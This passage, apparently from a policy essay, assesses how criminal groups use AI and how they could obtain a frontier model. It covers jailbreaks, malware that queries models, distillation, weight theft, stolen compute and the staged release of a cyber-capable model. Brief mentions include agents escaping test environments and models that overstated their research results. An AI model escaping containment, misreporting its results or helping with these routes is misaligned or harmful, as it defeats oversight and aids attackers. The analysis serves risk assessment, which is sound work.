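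Mainstream products therefore dominated, and they mostly helped people who could already program. Many of the success stories came from lawful jobs or hobbies. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malicious code. When one person posted a method for disguising malicious software with DeepSeek's help, another replied that if this was the next generation, threat analysts could finish work in an hour.

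AI made more difference to schemes that earn very little each time and so depend on volume. People used it to fill websites with text to attract advertising money, run fake social media accounts and produce e-books for sale, and some used it in romance fraud. These trades relied heavily on automation before language models existed, and AI has made them more crowded. Some romance fraudsters complained that they were losing victims to companion chatbots.

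In the study, Hughes and colleagues make the most direct statement yet about criminals building a frontier model, writing that "essentially no actors in the underground ecosystem" have the resources or knowledge to do it. This was an expectation based on earlier research into how cybercriminals innovate, and they didn't test it. What they then read on the forums is consistent with it, since the technical effort they describe went into getting round safeguards and adapting other people's products.

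### What changed in 2026

The researchers later extended the study to 10 July 2026 because so much had changed in the software industry around the turn of the year. The larger collection had 175,290 threads, and they chose 575 to read closely.

From January onwards, many people on the forums began using Claude for coding, as lawful programmers were also doing. They mostly used it to write the ordinary software that both legal and illegal businesses need. Beginners still struggled to produce anything useful. Some people discussed AI agents, but chiefly for routine administrative work and running fake accounts. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate, which the researchers took as a sign that the AI companies' safeguards were working fairly well.

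None of this seems to have made people rich. In a common kind of post, someone announced a finished program written with AI, then complained that nobody would pay for it. In one thread that the researchers call typical, people mentioned doing low-paid manual work to top up their income from fraud. Others swindled fellow criminals by selling them fake access to Claude.

So far, only the number of criminals using AI has changed, and there is no sign on the forums that they have begun to develop it. The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for earlier years because the researchers read fewer threads. Hughes and colleagues are still confident that AI had caused no major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime by mid-2026, and their main advice to governments and companies is "don't panic".

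The researchers have no product to sell, but Collier has long argued that most cybercrime is mundane, and these results fit that view. The larger problem is that open forums reveal little about closed groups, and the researchers deliberately left out organised crime groups and states. Some of the conversation may also have moved to Discord and Telegram.

Criminals who use AI successfully might keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed some kind of crime, people would be selling tools or guides for it on the forums. This is persuasive for anything that can be sold many times, but much less so for an unknown software flaw, which loses its value once the software's makers hear about it and fix it. A gang that had used AI to find such a flaw would have good reason not to mention it on a public forum.

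### A software flaw found with AI help

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported such a case, in which several prominent cybercriminals were planning together to break into many systems at once. They had a program that exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. It let an attacker who already had a valid password get past the second login check on a popular tool for managing computers. Google told the makers, and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

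The analysts had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped the criminals both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The program contained long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score, all typical of code written by a language model. That is good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that one found the flaw. To support the claim that a model helped find it, the analysts argued that the flaw was a mistake in the software's logic, where its makers had wrongly built in an exception to the rule. Current models are good at spotting such mistakes, which older automatic tools usually miss. But a skilled person could also have found the flaw and asked a model to write the program.

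Even on the strongest reading, these criminals were malicious users of AI rather than developers of it. Google doesn't know which model they used, but doesn't think it was Gemini, its own model. Still, the case weakens the view that AI only helps criminals write faster. Collier and Clayton thought very few people could discover new attacks. If a rented model can do part of that work, criminals could gain some of the benefits of research without employing researchers.

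Google can draw on its own investigations of break-ins and on what people ask Gemini, but it can't see the records of rival AI companies or of models that criminals run themselves. It also has a commercial interest in reporting that criminals use someone else's AI to find software flaws, because it sells security services, and the same report promotes two of its AI tools for finding and repairing such flaws. But the report is specific about what the flaw was and how the analysts reached their view, which makes it more useful than most warnings of this kind.

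There is also evidence of AI use by professional criminals who might never post about it on an open forum. In October 2026 the security company SOCRadar found seven unprotected servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. (Affiliates rent a group's software and carry out the attacks.) The servers held 8,257 AI messages, stolen passwords and 46 versions of the program that locks victims' files, according to *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026). We can't tell from the number of messages alone how much the AI helped.

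Other criminals have connected models directly to their malicious software. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group described five programs of this general kind, three of which attackers had already used. While running, one program from a group backed by the Russian government queried the model Qwen for commands to collect a victim's documents. Another looked for AI tools already on the victim's computer and used them to search for passwords. A third was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it, but its author had disabled that function, and the program couldn't yet harm anyone.

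None of the five included a model its developers had trained. Google cut off the developer of the program that called Gemini, much as OpenAI had cut off AkiraBot's operators.

### What the police and the AI companies report

Europol, the European Union's police agency, comes closest to saying that criminals build models. Its 2026 publication *The evolving threat landscape* describes malicious language models on the dark web as "built or adapted" to remove the restrictions in commercial products. That phrase covers both a new model and a jailbroken copy of an old one, so it doesn't establish that criminals develop their own. The source for the sentence is a 2025 article by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, not a police investigation, so it doesn't show that European police have found a gang training a language model.

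Europol reports that criminal networks engaged in fraud use AI to write call-centre scripts and to help with programming. Some use voice chatbots to make the first contact with large numbers of potential victims, so that human fraudsters spend their time only on the promising ones. According to industry information cited by Europol, the criminals often use public models they have jailbroken.

Europol's statements about AI agents are harder to reconcile. In the chapter on fraud, it describes agents that can plan and carry out operations alone as still "a developing driver for crime". In the closing chapter, it says criminals have "already begun" using agents that can conduct entire crimes with little or no human involvement. Both could be true if a few criminals have started and most haven't, but Europol gives no example to support the stronger statement.

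Researchers at Positive Technologies and ITMO examined 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks, and Kommersant reports that models acted alone or nearly alone in five of them. Not all five were crimes, since they included lawful searches for software flaws and tests in which agents got out of a closed environment and broke into real systems. A language model reportedly carried out the JadePuffer ransomware operation of July 2026 from start to finish, which shows that a criminal agent is possible, but such cases are still a small part of the public record.

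Member states send Europol intelligence from major investigations that nobody outside the police can see. But its 2026 assessment draws mainly on cases from 2025, so it contains little about the newest models. Europol also uses the assessment to argue that police forces need better access to private data and more AI of their own, and an alarming account of criminal AI supports that argument.

AI companies can see what people ask their models, but they learn little about what happens next. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money, sometimes more than $500,000. Another, apparently based in Britain, had used Claude to write ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought this person couldn't have written the difficult parts alone. The second example is evidence against the finding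 on the forums that beginners gain little from AI, though it is only one case.

In November 2025 Anthropic described a larger operation in which Claude did most of the work of spying on about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Hughes and colleagues point out that, by Anthropic's account, the hackers were automating common, freely available tools and had not invented new ones. They also cite critics who thought the attacks had a high failure rate. Because this was a state's operation, it is weak evidence of what a gang could do.

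OpenAI's October 2025 report is closer to the view from the forums. The company said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that they were mainly adding AI to old methods to work faster. Some were fraud operations that seemed to be in Cambodia and Myanmar, where the scam syndicates are among the few criminals who could pay to develop a frontier model. Fraudsters in that region were using ChatGPT, which suggests that even the syndicates may rely on existing models rather than build their own.

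These reports from Anthropic and OpenAI predate the much stronger models of 2026. The companies also choose which cases to publish. A report about catching criminals shows regulators and customers that the company is vigilant, and a dramatic one also advertises how capable its model is. Neither company can see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, so both are poorly placed to notice a gang altering one.

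### Built, altered or used

Jailbreaks, system prompts and new brand names do not change a model's weights, so they count as using the model rather than altering it. The clearest examples of alteration come from abuse communities, which retrain image models.

| Case | Category | Model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language model trained by criminals | Built | No known case | – |
| XRumer's CAPTCHA solver, 2008 | Built, but very narrow | The sellers' own | Sellers' claim |
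| Image models in abuse communities | Altered | Existing image models | Police and academic research |
| WormGPT, 2023 | Altered if the seller's claim was true, otherwise used | GPT-J | Outside analysis and a matching statement by developers |
| Luciferus, 2026 | Altered or used | Probably Qwen | Low-confidence judgement by Sophos |
| 212 services in Lin's study, 2023 | Used | Eight underlying services | Researchers' access to the services |
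| Two later chatbots called WormGPT | Used | Grok and Mixtral | Outside analysis |
| Kriminal.ai, 2026 | Used | Grok | Outside analysis |
| Unnamed chatbot, 2026 | Used | A Mistral model | Leaked source code |
| AkiraBot, 2024–25 | Used | An OpenAI model | Outside analysis, confirmed when OpenAI disabled the key |
| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | Used | Claude | Anthropic's records |
| Zero-day found with AI help, 2026 | Probably used | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Style of the code and type of flaw |
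| INC and The Gentlemen affiliates, 2026 | Probably used | Unclear | Messages on exposed servers |
| DIG AI and MessiahGPT, 2025–26 | Unclear | Unclear | Advertisements and press reports |

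## Routes by which a criminal group could obtain a frontier model

The sellers of criminal chatbots found that using somebody else's model was the cheapest way to get one. A group that wanted a frontier model under its own control could train one from scratch, download one, copy one by distillation or steal the weights. It might also steal computing power to avoid paying for training. Only stolen weights would let it match the leading developers immediately. Downloading is free and leaves a group about three months behind the best public models, so the expensive routes are hard to justify.

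### Training from nothing

Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose a frontier model needs 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour:

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- 69 million chip-hours × $2 = about $139 million.

To finish in 100 days, the group would need about 29,000 chips running continuously. The chips, with their servers and cooling, would draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

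The assumptions fit Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022. It can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used in training, and large runs typically achieve about 40% of that. Specialist firms rented it out for roughly $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. Each extra dollar per hour adds about $69 million to the cost of the run, so at $3 an hour it would cost $208 million. Newer chips cost more per hour but also do more work.

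The reported cost of a real model is similar. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). The research group Epoch AI estimates that training this model took 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost $46 million on the assumptions above.

The same calculation gives a rough price for other models in Epoch AI's data. The last column shows each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

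| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Final run at $2 per chip-hour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $29 million | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $46 million | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | $694 million | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | $92 million | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | $6 million | 146 |
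| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | 148 |

These are not the sums the companies paid, since some used older chips or owned their computers, but that can't explain such large differences between the models. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using about a tenth of the computing. Grok 4 apparently used more than 80 times as much computing as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower.

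The leading developers' training runs are also smaller than many people had assumed. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that some took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But McCandlish also thinks that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, in which case a newcomer would need more computing to get the same result.

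In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov considers a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0, which would cost $417 million. So $139 million is a reasonable estimate of the cost of a model near the frontier in 2026, but perhaps not of the best one.

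### What the $139 million leaves out

Before the final run, a developer does smaller runs to test ideas, most of which fail. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a $139 million run would be about 1.4% of one quarter's spending. Much of that spending goes on answering customers, which a gang wouldn't have to do, but a large share goes on research. Epoch AI earlier estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, most of it on experiments and other work besides the final runs of the models it released.

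A latecomer can skip some of the experiments, because developers, especially Chinese ones, have published a good deal about how they train their models, but it still has to get those methods working on its own machines. Fifty engineers at $500,000 a year, modest pay by the standards of the leading laboratories, would add $25 million annually. The group would also have to collect and clean trillions of words of text, and write or buy the difficult exercises that developers use in the later stages of training. A total of $300 million would not be surprising, and the first attempt might fail.

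A few syndicates could afford that, but they would have to obtain 29,000 chips without attracting attention. A commercial supplier would want to know who was renting so many. If a syndicate bought the chips instead, it would need a building with the power supply of a small town, and would have to keep the place secret from the electricity company and its own staff.

No criminal group is known to have done any of this. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in early 2026 that Xanthorox, a criminal service whose sellers said it ran on their own models, depended on jailbroken commercial models and freely available software for connecting them to other tools.

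The best argument against training a model from scratch is that a group using only published methods would probably produce something worse than the best open-weight model, which it could download for free. Training from scratch would make sense only for a group that expected to overtake the companies that publish those models, which would require ideas of its own.

### How long until it is cheap?

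Training a model to a given capability gets cheaper every year as developers find better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that the cost falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that costs $139 million to train now would cost about $23 million in a year and $4 million in two years.

If a model costs C today and the cost falls sixfold each year, it will cost C/6ᵗ after t years. A group with a budget of B can afford it once C/6ᵗ = B, which gives a delay of

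t = ln(C/B) / ln(6)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a cost of $139 million and a budget of $5 million, this is ln(27.8)/ln(6) = 3.33/1.79, or about 1.9 years.

The delay depends heavily on how fast the computing needed for a given performance falls. In 2024, Ho and a different set of colleagues found that it halved roughly every eight months, a little under a threefold reduction a year. Other estimates are well above sixfold. The table gives the delay for three rates and three budgets. The smallest budget is the $1.75 million a year that the Storm spammers may have earned before costs.

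| Budget | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 1.8 years | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| $5 million | 3.0 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| $1.75 million | 4.0 years | 2.4 years | 1.9 years |

The delay depends on the logarithm of the budget, so even large differences in wealth change it by only a year or two. A group with $20 million has more than ten times as much as Storm's owners, but if the cost of training the model fell sixfold a year, it could afford the model only about 16 months sooner. If chips also did 1.3 times as much work per dollar each year, the cost would fall 7.8-fold a year, and the delay for a $5 million budget would shrink from 1.9 to 1.6 years.

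A small group could wait longer than the formula suggests, partly because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a paper that compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. In runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, the older design needed six times as much computing to match the transformer. At 10¹⁷ operations it needed 28 times as much, and the paper projects 91 times at the scale at which Google's researchers introduced the transformer. A headline rate of improvement based on the largest runs therefore exaggerates the gain for a group with a small budget.

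The formula also assumes that the group learns about each improvement as soon as somebody makes it, but laboratories guard their best methods. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A gang is less able to learn such things than a rival company, which can at least hire people who know them.

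However, the table of models suggests that followers sometimes catch up much faster than the formula predicts. If costs fell sixfold a year, the drop from GPT-5's $92 million to Kimi K2.5's $8 million would have taken about 16 months, but it took less than six. The estimate for GPT-5 may be wrong, and two points on an index may understate a real difference between the models. American officials would also say that Moonshot had help from other companies' models.

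### Cheaper for the leaders too

Falling costs don't necessarily mean that a gang will eventually get ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more people afford to train a model of a given quality. The performance effect gives everyone who was already training models a better one for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, and others reach them later.

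Suppose a laboratory can spend $500 million on a training run and a gang can spend $5 million. If methods improve sixfold a year, both get six times as much for their money each year, and the laboratory keeps its hundredfold advantage. The gang can match the laboratory's first model after ln(100)/ln(6) = 2.6 years, but by then the laboratory has benefited from the same improvements. Faster progress would shorten the wait, to two years at tenfold a year, but no finite rate would eliminate it.

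The gang has to wait longer if the laboratory's budget is growing. According to Josh You, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. If its training runs grew at that pace, the gang in the example would need 3.3 years to match the model Anthropic trained a year from now. Many people may therefore eventually be able to build what only a few can build today, without any of them ever being first.

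The argument is weaker where performance has a ceiling. A fraudulent email that already passes as genuine gains little from a better model, so a fraudster using last year's model is at almost no disadvantage. The leaders' advantage matters more in work such as finding software flaws, where a stronger model can find flaws that a weaker one misses. It would matter most under Yudkowsky's first-mover effect, because the first AI past the threshold could stop everyone behind it.

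Followers could also catch up if the leaders stopped. Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that laboratories agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In the example, a complete halt of 2.6 years would let the gang catch up, provided it had somehow learned the laboratory's methods. A pause of a few months would narrow the gap by only a few months.

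### Downloading a model

Anyone can already download a model that is almost as good as the best ones on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 by finding when a proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, which is run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The highest score overall was 368, by Claude Fable 5.2.

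Gaps of this size have occurred before. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the frontier when Meta released its weights in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because published weights don't improve by themselves.

Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average for 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which criminals might care about more than general knowledge. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but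 eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the longer figure may be closer to what a user would notice.

All these measures compare open-weight models with proprietary models that are on sale. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The gap to the true frontier may therefore be larger, and nobody outside the laboratories can say by how much.

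The download is free, but the group needs computers to run the model. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill most of the memory of 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $280,000 a year to rent at $2 per chip per hour. A small fraud group might find that expensive, but it could rent the chips for an afternoon, use a smaller model, or pay one of the many companies that run open-weight models for customers. That company could then cut the group off.

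A group that holds the weights can also train them further, and Anthropic's figures suggest how much this can add. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well on a measure of the first, most general stage of training, yet their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133, then 140. The gain came from the later stage, in which the model practises tasks and the developers reward good results. A crime group that started with downloaded weights could put all its effort into this stage and choose the tasks itself. It would not need 29,000 chips, but it would need skilled staff and a good set of tasks.

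Criminals already take this route in its simplest form. Sellers have relabelled GPT-J, Mixtral and probably Qwen, all weak models by today's standards. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a test in which GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had fixed, but whose fixes had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The spammers that Kanich and colleagues studied could have paid for one with two weeks' takings.

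A criminal group that downloads a model can't be the first to have it, because the developer had it earlier and every other gang can download it the same day. But if the worry is only that criminals will have such a model soon after the leaders do, a delay of three to seven months means this has nearly happened.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a follower learn from a stronger model without having its weights. The follower needs access to the stronger model, an open-weight model to improve, and some engineers and chips.

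Companies have done this on a large scale. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason the gap between the two countries' models was narrowing. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

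What a gang could achieve depends on which account is right. If the Chinese companies' models owe most of their ability to distillation, a group with modest skills might copy a leading model fairly cheaply. If distillation was one factor among several, the companies also relied heavily on their own researchers and computers, which a gang lacks. The official had an interest in blaming copying, and people close to the companies in crediting the engineers, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have published enough original technical work to make the second account more plausible.

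Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a smaller campaign against Gemini, in which somebody sent more than 100,000 prompts in an apparent attempt to copy its reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign in progress and limited what the sender could learn. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At an assumed two cents an answer, the campaign against Gemini would have cost about $2,000 and the one against Claude about $320,000.

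A criminal group could raise those sums, and spammers have long experience of opening fake accounts in bulk. Terms of service wouldn't deter them either. Even so, Google traced the attempts it found to private companies and researchers around the world, and didn't mention criminal groups. It did suggest that someone could copy a coding model in order to run it without safeguards, which is a reason a criminal group might try.

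A copy made this way is normally worse than the original, and by the time it is finished the original is no longer the newest model. The open-weight lag is a fair guide to the best anyone can expect, because companies accused of distillation produced several of the leading open-weight models. A gang would be very unlikely to do better than Moonshot at distillation. It might manage to copy one narrow skill that open-weight models lack, much as the fine-tuned CAPTCHA solver beat a far more powerful general model at solving CAPTCHAs.

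### Stealing the weights

Theft is the only route that could give a group a leading laboratory's own model. If the thieves took an unreleased model, they would have something better than any paying customer could use. They would need a way into a well-defended company or help from somebody who works there. They would pay nothing towards the training, and the cost of the break-in would depend mostly on how well the company protected its files.

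People have taken weights before, though none of the known cases involved a leading language model:

- **NovelAI, 2022.** An intruder took the image-generating models and source code of this small American company, and the files soon spread across the internet.
- **Meta, 2023.** Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download.
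- **Mistral, 2024.** An older model of the company's appeared online. Its chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer.

Only the NovelAI case was a break-in. In the other two, someone with permission to hold the files passed them on. All three sets of weights became public, so whoever took them gained no lasting advantage.

Intruders have broken into larger companies without getting that far. A hacker who entered OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023 read employees' messages about their work but didn't reach the systems that held the models, according to the New York Times. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of companies in China. The files described Google's chips and the software that runs its data centres, but didn't include a model. Google Threat Intelligence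 Group saw no direct attack on frontier models in 2025 by the government-backed hackers and propaganda groups it tracks. This is limited reassurance, because it covers only those groups and a successful thief would try to avoid detection.

A group that stole the weights would still have to run them. A model designed for a company's own computers may need software the thieves didn't take, and they would get no updates or help from the company.

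The stolen model would also lose its value quickly. A group that stole Claude Fable 5.1 on its release day would have been 64 days ahead of anyone who waited for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In cybersecurity, the lead might have lasted six or seven months, on Barry's figures. Stealing an unreleased model would give a longer lead. A lead of months matters a great deal if the model can find flaws that defenders haven't repaired, but it leaves little time to recover the cost of a difficult break-in.

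Ordinary criminals might therefore prefer to sell the weights or demand a ransom for them. Ransomware gangs already threaten to publish stolen files when a victim won't pay, and a laboratory that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would be an attractive target. If the laboratory refused to pay, the gang might release the weights publicly. The gang would gain little from this, but doomsday groups and rival gangs would get a frontier model for free.

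### Other people's computers

Criminals could steal the computing power they would otherwise have to buy for the other routes. They have stolen it for years, mostly to mine cryptocurrency, and more recently to use AI models at someone else's expense. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described thieves who used stolen passwords to run AI models through other people's cloud accounts, and calculated that one victim could be charged more than $46,000 a day. The thieves could use leading models immediately, but only until the account's owner noticed, and they never had the weights.

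A frontier training run would be much harder to hide. A $139 million run spread over 100 days would cost $1.39 million a day, or 30 times Sysdig's figure. Thieves would have to divide the work among many victims, but a training run works best on thousands of identical chips in one building with very fast connections between them.

Thieves could get further with a smaller model. A Nebraska man pleaded guilty in 2024 to defrauding two cloud companies of about $3.5 million worth of computing over several months of 2021, which he used to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. At $2 an hour for an H100, $3.5 million would buy 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than half the estimated amount used to train DeepSeek-V3.2. His machines were far less suitable, and no known thief has used stolen computing on this scale to train a language model. Thieves have good reason to prefer mining cryptocurrency,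 which pays at once and needs no researchers.

Networks of infected home computers are a less promising route than their combined computing power suggests. A million machines, each with a graphics card that could do 10¹³ useful operations a second, could together perform 10²⁶ operations in 116 days. But machines that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. A trillion weights at one byte each would take more than four days to send over a home connection that uploads 20 million bits a second, and no ordinary graphics card could hold them in memory.

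Researchers have found ways to cut this traffic drastically. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers across three continents, using about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1,700 times fewer than 10²⁶. But the volunteers supplied data-centre chips that stayed switched on, whereas owners of infected computers turn them off at night.

### Could AI supply the researchers?

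Every route except theft and simply downloading a model requires skilled people, and gangs have trouble recruiting them. If AI could do the skilled work, a gang would need only money and chips.

AI already does much of the routine work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude writes a significant proportion of the company's code. It compares the model's progress to the career of an employee who starts with well-defined tasks, then takes on open-ended goals, and eventually decides which problems are worth working on. Anthropic says that today's AI can't yet design its own successor.

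Epoch AI tested the more inventive part in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human invention they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew about the method did better, but neither fully solved the task. In July, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

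These failures are only partly reassuring. The models were bad at producing new ideas, which a group would need to overtake the laboratories. But they were much better at implementing known ideas, which is the skill a group needs to follow the laboratories. A lack of engineers is therefore becoming less of an obstacle to copying the leaders, though overtaking them still requires inventive researchers. Models have also been improving quickly, so results from an October test may soon be out of date.

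Even perfect AI researchers would need chips for their experiments. METR credited AI with 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below 50%, because Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power. Karthik Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

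(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If a gang had as much research labour as a laboratory, all of it done by AI, but only a thousandth of the computing for experiments, it would progress at about 4.5% of the laboratory's speed (0.001^0.45). The exponent is one analyst's estimate, and the gang would also have to pay for the chips that run its AI labour. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs grow little. If that happens, the laboratories will have the best AI researchers first, and far more computers for them to use.

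## Limiting access to capable models

If the leading laboratories reach each new capability first, they can initially decide who may use it. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can choose its customers, filter their requests and cut them off. It has none of these controls over someone who has a copy of the weights, so a developer that plans to publish them has to make the model safer beforehand or accept the risk.

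### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had no plans to sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

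This is a staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few trusted users first and widens access later. Here the first users were defenders, who could repair their software before attackers had an equally good tool. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, so the restriction could only delay attackers. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations. But attackers can still find these flaws until they are repaired, so the benefit depends on how fast the repairs reach users.

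Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) describes a handful of people in a private online forum who had used the model regularly since the day it was announced. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model from leaked information about the company's practices. They reportedly didn't use it for attacks, but a criminal gang with a contact at the same contractor might have. The group could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it knew about them.

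### Was the danger overstated?

Holding a model back achieves little if attackers can already do the same things with other tools. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos' cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June, assessing the model's ability to find flaws separately from its ability to exploit them.

The evidence on exploitation was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others had relied on tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Britain's AI Security Institute also found a significant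 improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

The evidence on discovery was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But the partners were also spending far more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarmed video about the model, later put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at "50/50" (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

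Epoch AI seems about right that the jump was real, mainly in exploitation, and that general access would have forced everyone to repair software much faster. Its answer also suggests that the restriction could be useful until about November 2026, when an ordinary leading model would have reached the same level if the earlier trend continued.

### One model under two names

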